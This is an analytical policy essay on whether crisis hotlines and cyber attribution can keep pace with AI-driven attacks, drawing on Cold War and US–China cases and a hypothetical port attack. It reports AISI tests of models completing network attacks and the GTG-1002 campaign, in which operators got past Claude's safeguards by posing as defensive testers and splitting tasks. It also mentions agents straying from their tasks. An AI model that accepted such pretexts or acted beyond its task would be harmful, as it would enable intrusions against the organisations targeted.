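AISI also tests models on simulated company networks. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. Mythos Preview also completed the attack on a second network, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. The networks were small and undefended, and AISI gave the models their initial foothold, so the results don't show that an agent could take down a well-run port. They do suggest that an agent can carry out many steps of an attack without anybody approving each one, so that when the telephone rings in Torrin, there may be no human operator who knows what the agent has just done.

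### What GTG-1002 adds

GTG-1002 is the best-documented case of a state using agents in this way. In September 2025 the group used Claude against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful. The operators told the model that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were doing defensive tests, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work on its own. At the peak it made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic had first reported thousands per second and corrected the error a day later.

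People made the large decisions. They chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to go further, and the choice of what to steal. Anthropic counts perhaps four to six such decisions in each campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In another, Claude worked on a database for two to six hours and the human worked for five to twenty minutes.

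The campaign moved very quickly from one request to the next but still took hours or days overall, because the agents had a lot to do and the operators had to check their results. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a discovery. This is moderately good news for a crisis channel, because the operation lasted long enough for a call and somebody could have stopped it at each approval. Anthropic is the only source for most of this and sees only what people do with Claude. Agents that need fewer approvals would leave a shorter record and fewer people to ask.

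### Whether the minutes matter

The fast call to Torrin takes three hours, and an agent can finish attacking a network in 15 minutes. So a diplomatic call will rarely limit the damage, as Slammer and WannaCry already showed. But a hotline is mainly meant to stop the victim from hitting back at the wrong target, or harder than it needs to.

Let *C* be the time Halvia needs to get a useful answer, and *D* the time before it commits to a response. The call can help whenever *C* is shorter than *D*. The speed of the intrusion matters only if it shortens *D*. The debate over whether machine speed makes hotlines obsolete is mostly about how often that will happen.

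Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University thinks automated exchanges between countries could easily escalate too quickly for people to intervene. In his example, one country's defensive AI notices suspicious activity and responds automatically, and the other country takes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone has worked out what happened (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*). In the same dialogue between American and Chinese experts, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that an autonomous system may malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under somebody else's control, and the country it hits may be unable to tell whether the rival's government ordered the attack.

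Both arguments describe a mechanism, and Baptista and Chen report no case in which it has operated. The mechanism depends on what the defensive AI does. Most automated defence works inside the owner's own network, isolating a machine or cancelling a password, which gives a rival little reason to feel attacked. Jiang's loop needs a defence that acts outside that network. If Halvia had authorised its system to disable any server sending commands to its ports, the system would have knocked out the rented machines in Torrin at perhaps 02:12, along with whatever else the hosting company ran on them. If that included a hospital's records, Torrin's duty officer would have seen what looked like an unprovoked attack from a rival whose navy was at sea.

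The reply to Jiang and Sisson is that states have so far responded slowly. Hackers struck Sony Pictures on 24 November 2014. The FBI blamed North Korea on 19 December, and Washington announced sanctions two weeks later. The United States learned of the SolarWinds espionage campaign in December 2020 and imposed sanctions on Russia in April 2021. Western governments took seven or eight months to assign blame for WannaCry and NotPetya. If *D* is measured in weeks, a hotline that takes three hours, or even three days, is fast enough.

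Larger collections of cases support the same conclusion. Valeriano and Maness (2014), in *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11*, compiled the known cyber incidents and disputes between rival states. Only 20 of the 126 active pairs of rivals had used cyber operations against each other, and the operations were limited in number and severity. Kostyuk and Zhukov (2019), in *Invisible Digital Front*, matched cyberattacks against acts of violence in the war in Ukraine, with additional data from Syria. They found that the cyberattacks had little or no effect on the fighting and that hackers on both sides struggled to keep up with events on the battlefield.

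That is decent evidence that states have not treated cyberattacks as a reason to start shooting, but weaker evidence about machine speed. Both datasets contain only incidents that became public, from a period when people planned operations over weeks and approved them one by one. The hackers in Ukraine had trouble keeping up partly because hacking was slow work, and agents that issue 1,500 commands an hour may remove that obstacle. The restraint in the data may also have depended on the delay, because officials who needed a month to establish who was responsible could calm down in the meantime.

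*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a war game in which 580 players took the part of national leaders in a crisis between nuclear-armed states. The researchers varied whether a team could hack the rival's nuclear command system, meaning the networks through which leaders receive warnings and order a launch, and whether the team's own system was vulnerable. Having a vulnerable system gave teams no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons sooner. Teams that trusted their own ability to hack the rival were more dangerous, because that confidence encouraged them to plan aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces.

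The game supports the reply to Jiang on the first decision, since players who were uncertain and frightened did not rush. But players who learned that their command system was vulnerable tended to hand launch authority to lower levels or automate it, which helps Jiang's case. They did not act faster during the game, but the system they set up would act faster next time. Because players had nothing real to lose, the results are better for comparing conditions than for predicting what a cabinet would do.

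### Where the reply fails

A call is most clearly too slow when a government has delegated authority to software to respond outside its own network, because *D* falls to seconds and no channel can be quick enough for the first exchange. A call might still prevent the next exchange if the people on each end can switch their systems off while they talk. Limiting that authority beforehand would be more useful. Sisson wants humans to keep sole authority to start AI-enabled attacks on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure, which would require at least one person's decision between an alarm and a serious response. Halvia's cabinet could get a similar effect at home by keeping its automated defences inside its own borders.

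Attacks on nuclear command systems shorten *D* for a different reason. A government that thinks it is losing the ability to order a launch may feel it has to decide while it still can. Sisson, Jiang and their colleagues think an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to judge whether the other had attacked. In a policy brief, Jiang (2026) adds that an attack on a satellite or ground station could also compromise nuclear command, so an intruder in a commercial satellite network might unintentionally cause the same alarm.

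The intrusion may also be old. Espionage typically goes unnoticed for about four months, according to Mandiant's median, and some of the tools Mandiant tracks have stayed in place for nearly 400 days. A government that searches its command network because of a crisis may find software that a rival planted months earlier to gather intelligence. To the people who find it, it will look like preparation for a strike, and they will feel that they have very little time, however slowly the rival worked.

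A military crisis shortens the time available even when the target of a cyberattack is ordinary. Officials who normally take months to respond to a cyberattack are already making other decisions within hours, and the attack becomes one more reason to take military action. In May 2019, during several days of rocket fire and air strikes, Israel's military said it had blocked a Hamas cyberattack and then bombed the building where the hackers worked. Hamas is not a state with a hotline to Israel, and the two were already fighting, so the case is weak evidence about how a war might begin. But it shows that a military response to hacking need not take weeks when air strikes are already under way.

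Halvia is somewhere in between. Nobody has fired a shot, but its navy is at sea and the ministers have a counter-attack ready to approve. They might reasonably cut the network links at 03:00, which is reversible and does little harm to anyone in Torrin, and hold the counter-attack until they have heard back. That would give the call its two hours. Between the United States and China, two hours would probably not be enough. If Freeman and McFarland are right that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, an American president could have to hold off for days.

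## Whether a rival answers the call

The timetable for Halvia's call assumes someone in Torrin will pick up. In past crises, Moscow has generally answered Washington, though not always usefully, while Beijing has often refused American calls or left them waiting.

### Moscow and Washington

The Moscow–Washington hotline began as a teletype link, and for almost four years the two governments sent nothing of substance over it. The State Department's *Editorial Note* dates the first real message to 7:59 a.m. Washington time on 5 June 1967, the first day of the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, asked the United States to press Israel to stop fighting, and President Johnson replied within an hour. The Liberty Incident's web page *Hot Line* lists nine messages from Moscow and eleven from Washington by 10 June.

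The State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* gives transmission times for many of them. On 10 June Johnson answered three of Kosygin's messages in 51, 74 and 27 minutes, although four replies earlier in the week had taken more than two hours. Translators usually had a spoken English version ready within ten minutes, so most of the delay came from deciding what to say. On the evening of 6 June Johnson spent 46 minutes with his senior advisers in the Situation Room and approved a reply half an hour later, which went out 38 minutes after that.

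The closest precedent for Halvia's problem came on 8 June, when the USS Liberty, an American naval ship, came under attack off the Egyptian coast. Cables reprinted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* show that by 9:39 a.m. in Washington the American fleet commander had declared the attackers hostile, without naming them, and authorised his pilots to destroy them if necessary. Secretary of State Dean Rusk later told senators that officials had thought Egypt, a Soviet partner, was probably responsible (Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*). The cables also show that at 10:15 a State Department official told the Soviet embassy that eight aircraft were on their way, only to investigate. He did not mention that the pilots had permission to fire.

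Meanwhile Israel had told the American naval attaché in Tel Aviv that its forces had attacked the ship by mistake. His cable reached the Pentagon at 10:45. Johnson sent Kosygin the news over the hotline at 11:17, and at 12:20 Kosygin replied that he had passed it on to President Nasser of Egypt. By then the information was partly out of date, because the fleet had recalled its aircraft at 10:40.

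Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow thought the exchange showed why the link existed. He was probably right, since Moscow might otherwise have taken the aircraft for an American intervention on Israel's side. But Israel, not the hotline, established who had attacked the Liberty, by admitting it within about two hours. Rusk told the Israeli ambassador that the speed of the admission may have avoided very serious consequences. If the attacker had stayed silent, Johnson would have had nothing to correct, and American pilots might have been looking for Egyptian boats to sink.

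Johnson also used the line to deny an accusation. On 6 June he complained that the Soviet press and radio were calling the United States a participant in the aggression, when it had only urged restraint (State Department's *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*). A partly censored White House memo of 8 June mentions that the Soviets were closely watching American and British forces, and that no American or British aircraft had joined the fighting. Moscow may therefore have known from its own ships and radar that Johnson was telling the truth. A government that accuses another of a cyberattack can seldom check the denial by watching the other's forces in this way.

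Kosygin also used the hotline to apply pressure. JTA's *Reader's Digest Reports Kosygin Hot Line Pressure on LBJ* (1968) summarises a magazine account, based on interviews with participants, in which Kosygin indicated that Moscow was prepared to risk nuclear war over Israel's advances. Johnson replied in writing and sent part of the Sixth Fleet towards Syria.

Governments again combined words with military signals during the Middle East war of October 1973. On 24 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warned President Nixon that Moscow might act alone to enforce the ceasefire. The Soviet ambassador read the letter by telephone to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's secretary of state. Washington put its forces around the world, including nuclear forces, on alert before it delivered a written answer. The two governments could communicate easily throughout, but each still thought the other needed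 to see a threat.

### The cyber channel in October 2016

The United States is known to have used a channel built for cyber incidents once, when it sent Moscow a message over the 2013 link between the American and Russian risk reduction centres. Russian intelligence had stolen emails from the Democratic Party and leaked them during the American presidential campaign, and someone was scanning state election systems from servers that belonged to a Russian company. The Obama administration wrote to Moscow about this activity on 31 October 2016, eight days before the election. The White House later confirmed the message in a statement that Election Law Blog reproduces from a press report.

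Only part of the text is public. NBC Philadelphia quotes an extract from an official, which says that "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace" and that Washington would hold Russia to those standards. A senior intelligence official called the message muddled because it drew no clear line and named no consequences. *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016), a post on a blog about secure communications, reports this criticism and argues that the channel was a poor fit because it was designed for technical information about intrusions that could be mistaken for an attack. The author suspects that the White House wanted a written message and thought the leaders' hotline too dramatic.

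American officials gave two explanations. One told the columnist who disclosed the message that using this channel "was part of the messaging" (Wiener Zeitung's *In confronting a meddling Russia, deterrence should come before detente*). Susan Rice, the national security adviser, told senators that she did not consider the choice escalatory. Russians had often objected that Washington was not using the standard official channels, and she wanted to remove that excuse. If American officials disagreed about whether the channel added emphasis, the Russians must have found it hard to tell.

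The third volume of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* gives the most complete account of the reply. It records eight messages, four from each government, only three of them substantive. The Americans sent a warning and then more technical information. The Russians denied any connection with the activity and said they had also been victims of some of it.

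The effect of this message is hard to judge because it was the last of at least five warnings. President Obama had confronted Vladimir Putin in person in September, and the American side considered the warning delivered then. Officials told the committee that the warnings had worked, since they saw no attempt to falsify votes. The committee was less sure, having found that Russian military intelligence was still examining county election websites in October and that, days before the vote, its officers sent more than 100 emails carrying malicious software to election officials in Florida. The warnings may have discouraged something worse, but they did not stop the operation.

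The 2016 exchange shows that a cyber channel can get an answer from a hostile government even when relations are poor, as they were two years after Russia annexed Crimea. But the answer gave Washington little it could use. Torrin might likewise send Halvia a prompt, courteous denial at 05:15 and claim, perhaps truthfully, that it is under attack too.

### Beijing and Washington

The American record with China is worse. The table combines the cases in Freeman and McFarland with those in Kevin Chen's RSIS commentary.

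| Date | Incident | American attempt | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Clinton calls Jiang Zemin | Jiang refuses the call for several days and suspends military contacts |
| April 2001 | American spy plane and Chinese fighter collide near Hainan | The ambassador calls the foreign ministry | The ministry answers after 12 hours |
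| December 2016 | Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | Radio messages ask for its return | The ship acknowledges the messages, then ignores them |
| Autumn 2020 | Beijing fears an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley, the top US officer, uses the defence link | His counterpart takes the call |
| January 2021 | Rioters storm the US Capitol | Milley calls General Li Zuocheng | They talk for over an hour |
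| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House, visits Taiwan | Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin try to reach their counterparts | Neither gets through, and Beijing cancels military talks |
| February 2023 | American aircraft shoot down a Chinese balloon | Austin calls on the defence link | The defence minister, Wei Fenghe, refuses |

Karson and Koh write that calls on the presidential hotline went unanswered in 1999 and 2001, but Freeman and McFarland describe the 2001 call as one from the ambassador in Beijing, which the ministry eventually answered. The second account is more specific and probably more accurate. If it is right, Americans have tried an actual hotline in fewer of these crises than people often suggest. Washington apparently did not use the defence link over the drone in 2016. The two governments set up a cybercrime hotline that year, but Freeman and McFarland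 report no use of it in a crisis.

Some of the silence may have been due to misjudgement. While the balloon was still over the United States, American diplomats asked about it and at first got no reply. Beijing then released information slowly, evidently because it did not think the balloon mattered much, according to Chen. By the time the US shot it down, Secretary of State Antony Blinken had called off a visit to Beijing. The US had understood the defence link to be for this kind of incident.

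### Safety device or cover for speeding

American officials regard a hotline as a safety measure. Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defence secretary, called the Moscow line "invaluable in major crises" in 1983, and Washington and Moscow used it dozens of times during the Cold War. On this view, both governments want to avoid an accidental war, so neither has a reason to leave a message unanswered.

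Freeman and McFarland think that Chinese leaders see hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders", because an American navy that trusts them may sail closer to China. Agreeing on rules for encounters at sea would also help to legitimise patrols that Beijing wants to end. Chinese officials would rather discuss what they call the root cause, Washington's failure to respect China's core interests.

Chinese statements support parts of this. After Wei refused Austin's call, the defence ministry said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue, implying that the caller has to earn a conversation. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that Washington and Moscow could be open with each other because they were militarily balanced, and that China, as the weaker power, cannot safely be as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University writes that Beijing puts building its capacity to retaliate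 ahead of "reassurance and risk reduction" and prefers a high level of secrecy. According to Chen, the 2020 edition of the Chinese military's *Science of Military Strategy* suggests using unavoidable crises for political ends. Answering a call too early in such a crisis might then look like giving in.

None of these statements says outright that Beijing stays silent to send a message. Foreign analysts infer that from its behaviour. Another explanation is that officials wait for the top leadership to decide, and a junior official who talks to a foreign government before then risks accusations of foreign influence. This explains a 12-hour delay better than it explains Wei's refusal, which came with a public justification.

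In both calls that Chinese generals accepted, Beijing feared that the United States might attack, and Milley was calling to say that it would not. In the cases where American attempts failed, Beijing either felt wronged or was being asked to explain itself. Seven cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that Chinese leaders answer when they are frightened and the caller can reassure them.

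This is a problem for anyone hoping to use such a line during an ambiguous cyberattack. If American ports were failing and the code pointed to China, Washington would be calling with a question that sounded like an accusation, as it did over the balloon. A call to say that Washington was not responsible for failures at Chinese ports would be more like Milley's, and more likely to be answered.

### Whether a quieter channel would survive

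Karson and Koh accept that political shocks can disrupt any US–China channel, but think careful design would help. They want their proposed channel to carry only technical information, and officials to use it regularly so that it stays familiar. They also want civilian agencies to run it, because Beijing often punishes Washington by cutting military contacts. They would prefer the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China as the Chinese partners. The latter regulates the internet and AI, has technical staff and is close to the leadership. They hope a notification could then reach experts without first going up the political chain.

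There is some support for this in the record. The risk reduction centres handled arms control notices all year round, which may be partly why Russia answered in 2016, even though nobody had used their cyber channel before. In the 1950s American and Chinese diplomats kept talking while neither government recognised the other and President Eisenhower was making nuclear threats. Freeman and McFarland say the talks may have been little more than structured shouting matches, but credit them with reducing the risk of war at several points. China's internet registry also helped contain the Conficker worm after foreign volunteers made a narrow request that blamed nobody.

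The counterexamples are closer to the present subject. In 2014, after the United States indicted Chinese hackers with alleged ties to the military, Beijing suspended its participation in a joint cybersecurity working group. The group had a narrow subject and was led by diplomats, but a dispute about who was behind some hacking still ended it. The two militaries' regular maritime safety talks also failed in 2020, when the Chinese delegation stayed away in a dispute over the agenda, and again in 2022. A channel can also be useless while officially open, as with the defence link, which Beijing never formally suspended in 2022 or 2023.

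So the case for a narrow remit is stronger than the case for routine use, and the advantage of civilian hosts is mostly untested. Moving the hotline from the military to a civilian regulator would avoid one kind of retaliation. It would not help if the regulator also had to wait for the leadership, as Freeman and McFarland's account of the Chinese system implies it would.

Chen would reserve the hotlines for real emergencies instead of using them routinely, so that Beijing comes to see a call as a last resort rather than a way for Washington to escape the consequences of its own actions. He would build trust through unofficial meetings between officers and scholars. Such meetings helped in 2020, when participants passed Chinese fears of an attack to the Pentagon before Milley called. Chen's advice and Karson and Koh's could both be right if leaders had a line they rarely used and technicians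 had a separate one they used every week.

### What silence would mean to the caller

In every American call to Beijing in the table, both governments knew whose aircraft, ship or balloon was involved. The damage was not spreading, so Washington could wait, although Beijing's silence was insulting and sometimes harmful. Halvia does not know who is attacking its ports, and at 03:10 it may treat an unanswered call as evidence that the rival is responsible.

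How much evidence Torrin's silence provides depends on how Torrin normally behaves. Suppose Halvia's ministers think there is a 40 percent chance that Torrin's government ordered the attack, which is odds of 2 to 3. Silence multiplies those odds by the probability that a guilty Torrin would stay silent, divided by the probability that an innocent one would. The figures in these three cases are invented.

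- Torrin ignores most calls in a crisis, 90 percent of them when guilty and 80 percent when innocent. The ratio is 1.125, and the ministers' estimate barely moves, from 40 to 43 percent.
- Torrin normally answers, and would stay silent only 20 percent of the time if innocent, but 90 percent if guilty. The ratio is 4.5, and the estimate rises to 75 percent.
- A guilty Torrin would have a denial ready and would stay silent only 30 percent of the time. An innocent one would still be trying to find out what had happened, and would be silent 60 percent of the time. The ratio is 0.5, and the estimate falls to 25 percent.

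The second case is a problem for hotline designers because the more reliably a rival answers, the more alarming its silence becomes, even if the duty officer is asleep or malicious software has disabled the line. The third case is roughly how Russia behaved in 2016, when it replied to the accusation and denied everything. Frightened ministers are unlikely to consider that case and will probably assume that an innocent government would have answered.

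Christian Ruhl's text line, on which a junior official can confirm receipt, would help a good deal here. According to Freeman and McFarland, Ruhl also points out that a text-only line is easier to protect from damage, which matters if the attack reaches the telephone network.

Halvia can also send messages that do not need an answer. In his note about the Liberty, Johnson asked Kosygin only to see that the right people were told, and the note would have been useful even if Kosygin had never replied. At 03:10 Halvia could write that it is cutting its network links with Torrin, that the step is temporary, and that its navy has no new orders. Torrin's leaders may not reply for a day, but they would be less likely to mistake the cut for the start of an attack.

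## What a state can say before it knows who attacked

Halvia knows what its own navy is doing and can tell Torrin. It knows far less about the attack, and will probably identify the attacker long after a message would have been most useful. But attribution involves several smaller questions, and Halvia can answer some of them within the hour.

### Machines, people and governments

When people ask who is responsible for an intrusion, they may mean the machine it came from, the person who launched it or the party ultimately to blame. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin uses an invented attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco to show how much these can differ. The traffic comes from an 84-year-old woman's computer in Arkansas, which a man in Greece is controlling. He is a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime gang. The head of the gang recently had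 dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence, who complained about some activity at the San Francisco site, but neither of them mentioned hacking.

Investigators trace machines mainly through logs. The attacked computer records the address that connected to it, public registers show which internet provider holds that address, and the provider may be able to name the customer. That leads to Karen, and searching her computer under a warrant may lead to Greece. If she lived abroad, the investigators would need her government's help or have to break into her machine themselves. Sometimes the trail ends because the provider has already deleted its records or puts many customers behind one address.

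Anyone could have been at the keyboard in Greece, so investigators need other evidence to identify George. *Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents* (Kastelic, 2022) lists the usual clues, including language mistakes, keyboard layout, web address registration details, typing rhythm and the intruders' working hours. Like a fingerprint, a typing rhythm can show that one person carried out two intrusions, but investigators cannot name the intruder unless they already have a sample of that person's typing on file.

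None of this shows whom George acted for. Lin thinks one could make a plausible case against Greece, China, the gang or Russia, and that choosing between them is partly a legal and political decision. Kastelic explains that, under the law of state responsibility, a state answers for its own organs and for anyone it instructs, directs or controls. It is not responsible merely because an attack came from its territory or the attacker is its national. Courts have differed over how much control is required. The International Court of Justice has required the state to have directed or enforced the particular acts. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted less if the group was organised and the state paid and equipped it and helped plan its activities. Several governments prefer the stricter test for cyber operations.

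Governments that want to hide can exploit this by having outsiders carry out their attacks. *Honing Cyber Attribution*, a journal article, treats such delegation as a serious obstacle to enforcement, but also concludes that states are likely to be behind these attacks under a much narrower range of conditions than most people assume.

In a 2013 report that Lin uses as a worked example, the security firm Mandiant linked a group it called APT1 to machines, people and a government. It traced the machines to blocks of internet addresses in Shanghai and found that most of the intruders' remote connections used a simplified Chinese keyboard setting. It built profiles of several members by following email addresses across the web, though it was unsure of their real names. It then matched the group, with high confidence, to Unit 61398 of the Chinese military, which had a similar mission and resources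 in the same area. The only alternative it allowed was that another secret organisation of Chinese speakers was running the same kind of campaign right outside the unit's gates.

APT1's campaign had lasted about seven years, which gave Mandiant a great deal to compare. Kastelic cites Kaspersky, a Russian security company, as saying that successful attribution always relies on data collected over many earlier years. Halvia's technicians have a few minutes of new traffic and one resemblance to an old tool.

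### How long accusations have taken

The table counts the days from five well-known incidents to the first formal statement in which a Western government blamed another state.

| Incident | Date | First formal attribution | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | 24 November 2014 | 19 December 2014, by the FBI | 25 |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | 18 December 2017, by the White House | 220 |
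| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | 15 February 2018, by the British government | 233 |
| SolarWinds | 13 December 2020 (disclosure) | 15 April 2021, by the White House | 123 |
| Viasat | 24 February 2022 | 10 May 2022, by the US, Britain and the EU | 75 |

The Viasat attack disabled satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe as Russia invaded, yet Western governments took 75 days to blame Russia. The SolarWinds figure understates how long attribution took, because the intruders had been inside some networks since the spring of 2020.

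Officials sometimes assigned blame sooner and more loosely. Ukraine's security service blamed its Russian counterparts for NotPetya after four days. American agencies described the SolarWinds intruders as "likely Russian in origin" after 23 days, without accusing the Russian government. A British minister blamed North Korea for WannaCry in a radio interview in October 2017, nearly two months before the White House did.

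Part of the delay is a choice. In January 2018 the Washington Post reported that the CIA had concluded in November 2017, with high confidence, that Russian military intelligence created NotPetya. The public accusation came about three months after that conclusion. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023) describes the trade-off in accusing a state publicly. An accusation can set a standard of behaviour and warn others, but it can also expose intelligence and provoke the accused state. Governments also like to accuse in groups, which takes longer, and some members may have to take the evidence on trust because they cannot check it.

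The United States attributed the Sony attack quickly because, according to Lin, it reportedly already had monitoring equipment in networks that an adversary might use. Few governments can do this, and those that can are reluctant to admit it.

The delay is less of a problem for a crisis channel than the table suggests, since a government can tell a rival privately what it is not ready to publish. Kastelic thinks a private accusation strains relations less than a public one and lets the two governments go through the evidence together. But it is also somewhat less of a deterrent, because it does little harm to the attacker's reputation.

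### What low, moderate and high confidence mean

Intelligence agencies attach confidence levels to their judgements, and foreign governments can easily misread them. ODNI's *ICD 203*, the standard that American analysts follow, separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgement. Likelihood runs from remote to nearly certain. Confidence depends on how much good evidence there is and how coherent the reasoning is. An analyst could judge it likely that Torrin's military attacked the ports but have low confidence in that judgement because it rests on one piece of code. To avoid confusion, analysts are supposed to put likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, as Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* explains.

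The standard doesn't define the confidence levels. The National Intelligence University found that most American agencies had settled on high, moderate and low but disagreed about the criteria. The security company Sophos publishes its own, fairly typical definitions. High confidence means good reporting from several sources, few gaps and little sign of deception, though the judgement may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is plausible and credibly sourced but not well enough corroborated. Low confidence usually means the evidence is thin or questionable, not that the accused is probably innocent.

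Agencies can disagree even when they work together. *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* quotes the January 2017 American assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election, in which the agencies expressed high confidence about the role of Russian military intelligence. The agencies also judged that Vladimir Putin had hoped to help Donald Trump win, but the CIA and the FBI had high confidence in that judgement while the National Security Agency had moderate confidence.

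Officials can also mistake confidence about which machines were used for confidence about which government was responsible. Suppose Halvia's analysts are 95 percent sure that the commands come from servers in Torrin. They think there is a 60 percent chance that the people using those servers are the group behind the old tool, and an 80 percent chance that this group, if it is involved, is acting for Torrin's military intelligence. Multiplying the three gives about 46 percent. These figures are invented, and the true chance would be a little higher because Torrin could also have used some other group. A minister who hears "95 percent" and "Torrin" in one briefing may not notice that the chance Torrin's government is responsible is less than half. It would be better to give a separate confidence level for each of the three judgments.

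### From "something is happening" to "we hold you responsible"

In 2015 UN members endorsed eleven voluntary norms for state conduct in cyberspace. According to UNIDIR (2026), diplomats still tend to confuse them with binding law. Three apply to these early conversations. States should consider all relevant information about an incident, including its context and the difficulty of attribution. They should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts. And they should respond to appropriate requests for help when someone attacks another state's critical infrastructure. A UN expert group added guidance on each in 2021.

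The weakest claim Halvia can make is that its port systems began failing at 02:10 and it does not know why. To say this, it needs only to have noticed the failures. Lin points out that investigators have to separate malicious acts from faults and operator errors before they ask who is responsible. Halvia should also leave open whether the failures are malicious, since the CrowdStrike outage would have looked much the same for the first few minutes. Sending this message would reveal to a rival that Halvia's ports are failing while its navy is at sea, but if Torrin is responsible, it already knows. Halvia can have high confidence in the list of failures and need not attach a confidence level to anything else.

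A little later, Halvia can send indicators of compromise, which are traces such as fingerprints of the malicious files and the addresses of the servers giving the commands. It first has to check that they come from this attack and not from an older infection on the same machines. Other countries can use the traces to protect themselves, but if Torrin is responsible, it would learn what Halvia has found and could abandon those servers. Some traces might also reveal how Halvia monitors foreign networks. Halvia should have high confidence in a file copied from a port computer and low confidence in the resemblance to Torrin's old tool. Halvia might do better to leave out the resemblance, because Torrin would read it as an accusation.

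Halvia can say that the traffic is coming from Torrin's territory if it knows where the servers are, even if it doesn't know who rented them. But attackers can easily hide or manipulate geographical evidence, as Kenny notes in *Case Studies in the Attribution of Cyber Operations to a State*. Under the UN guidance, an affected state should notify the state that the activity is coming from, and the notified state should acknowledge receipt. The notice does not imply that the notified state is responsible, and the acknowledgement does not imply that it agrees. Halvia can therefore write that it has high confidence about the location of the servers and no view about the government's involvement. Both points belong in the same message, because ministers in Torrin will pay more attention to the first.

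Torrin can't knowingly allow an attack it hasn't heard about, but once it receives this message it should take reasonable steps to stop the attack. If it does nothing, Halvia has a complaint that does not depend on who launched the attack. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946. The court never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned anyone.

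A request for help goes further, because Halvia has to know what it wants Torrin to do, such as preserve the servers' records and then disconnect the servers. The UN group recommended common templates so that a request is complete and the reply gives a timeframe, a scope and any conditions. The receiving state isn't expected to guarantee a result. If Torrin is innocent, Halvia may get evidence that it cannot collect itself, but if Torrin is guilty, the request shows it which records to destroy. The request doesn't need a confidence level about responsibility, and neither did the one to China's internet registry over Conficker.

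The norms may not cover an attack by a runaway AI agent. The norm about territory concerns "internationally wrongful acts", and the one about assistance concerns "malicious" acts. An attack that nobody ordered may be neither, so an unhelpful government could argue that those two norms don't apply, although the guidance on considering all relevant information covers any incident. Halvia can avoid the argument by describing the damage and asking for help without saying whether the act was wrongful or malicious.

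Holding Torrin responsible requires an answer at all three levels, and Halvia's evidence should be strong enough for the response it plans. Kastelic distinguishes between retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful steps such as expelling diplomats, and countermeasures, which would be illegal if the other state had not broken the law first. Retorsion against an innocent state damages relations, while a countermeasure against one violates the law. Before taking a countermeasure, the injured state must also call on the other state to stop and notify it of the planned measure. The countermeasure should be non-forcible, proportionate and as reversible as possible.

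Of Halvia's two options at 03:00, cutting the network links is probably retorsion, but knocking out servers in Torrin would have to be justified at least as a countermeasure. Halvia has neither the evidence for that nor the time to give notice. Kastelic also warns against basing even an unfriendly response on clues such as language or working hours alone. In the Albanian case, the court allowed more room for inference because the direct evidence lay in territory that Albania controlled, but it also required fully conclusive evidence for exceptionally grave charges. A victim of a cyberattack can expect to face both inaccessible evidence and a high standard of proof.

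Governments that accuse in public often show little of their evidence. Rupp and Paulus compared 164 official attributions, 109 by the United States and the rest by Germany, Australia and Japan. All described the operation, but only some mentioned evidence, and only a few stated a level of confidence or likelihood. American indictments usually include more. In *Attribution by Indictment*, Keitner counts more than a dozen implicating China, Iran, Russia and North Korea between 2014 and the time of her essay, ten of them from 2018. They name individuals as well as states, but prosecutors need evidence that would stand up in court, so an indictment is of no use in the first week. Kuehn (2023) observes that public attributions have no absolute measure of success because governments make them for different reasons.

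### How AI changes the evidence

AI weakens some kinds of evidence much more than others. Zeltser, a security practitioner, lists six that analysts weigh: the victim, the reason for choosing it, the attackers' methods, their tools, traces of their identity, and the servers and addresses they use. AI most weakens the evidence from methods, tools and identity. Human hackers can give themselves away by misspelling English words, typing at a recognisable rhythm and stopping work in the evening. An AI agent can avoid these clues by writing fluent text in whatever language its operator picks and working all night, and it can produce new code for each target. Much of Mandiant's case against APT1 rested on keyboard settings and email addresses that people had carelessly reused. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked for technology to recognise individual hackers by their behaviour,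 including how they type. That technology would presumably help less against an AI agent, which doesn't type.

The choice of victim is still evidence of the attacker's intent, but weaker than it was before AI agents. An agent that picks its own targets, or has strayed from its task, may have hit Halvia's ports during a naval exercise by coincidence.

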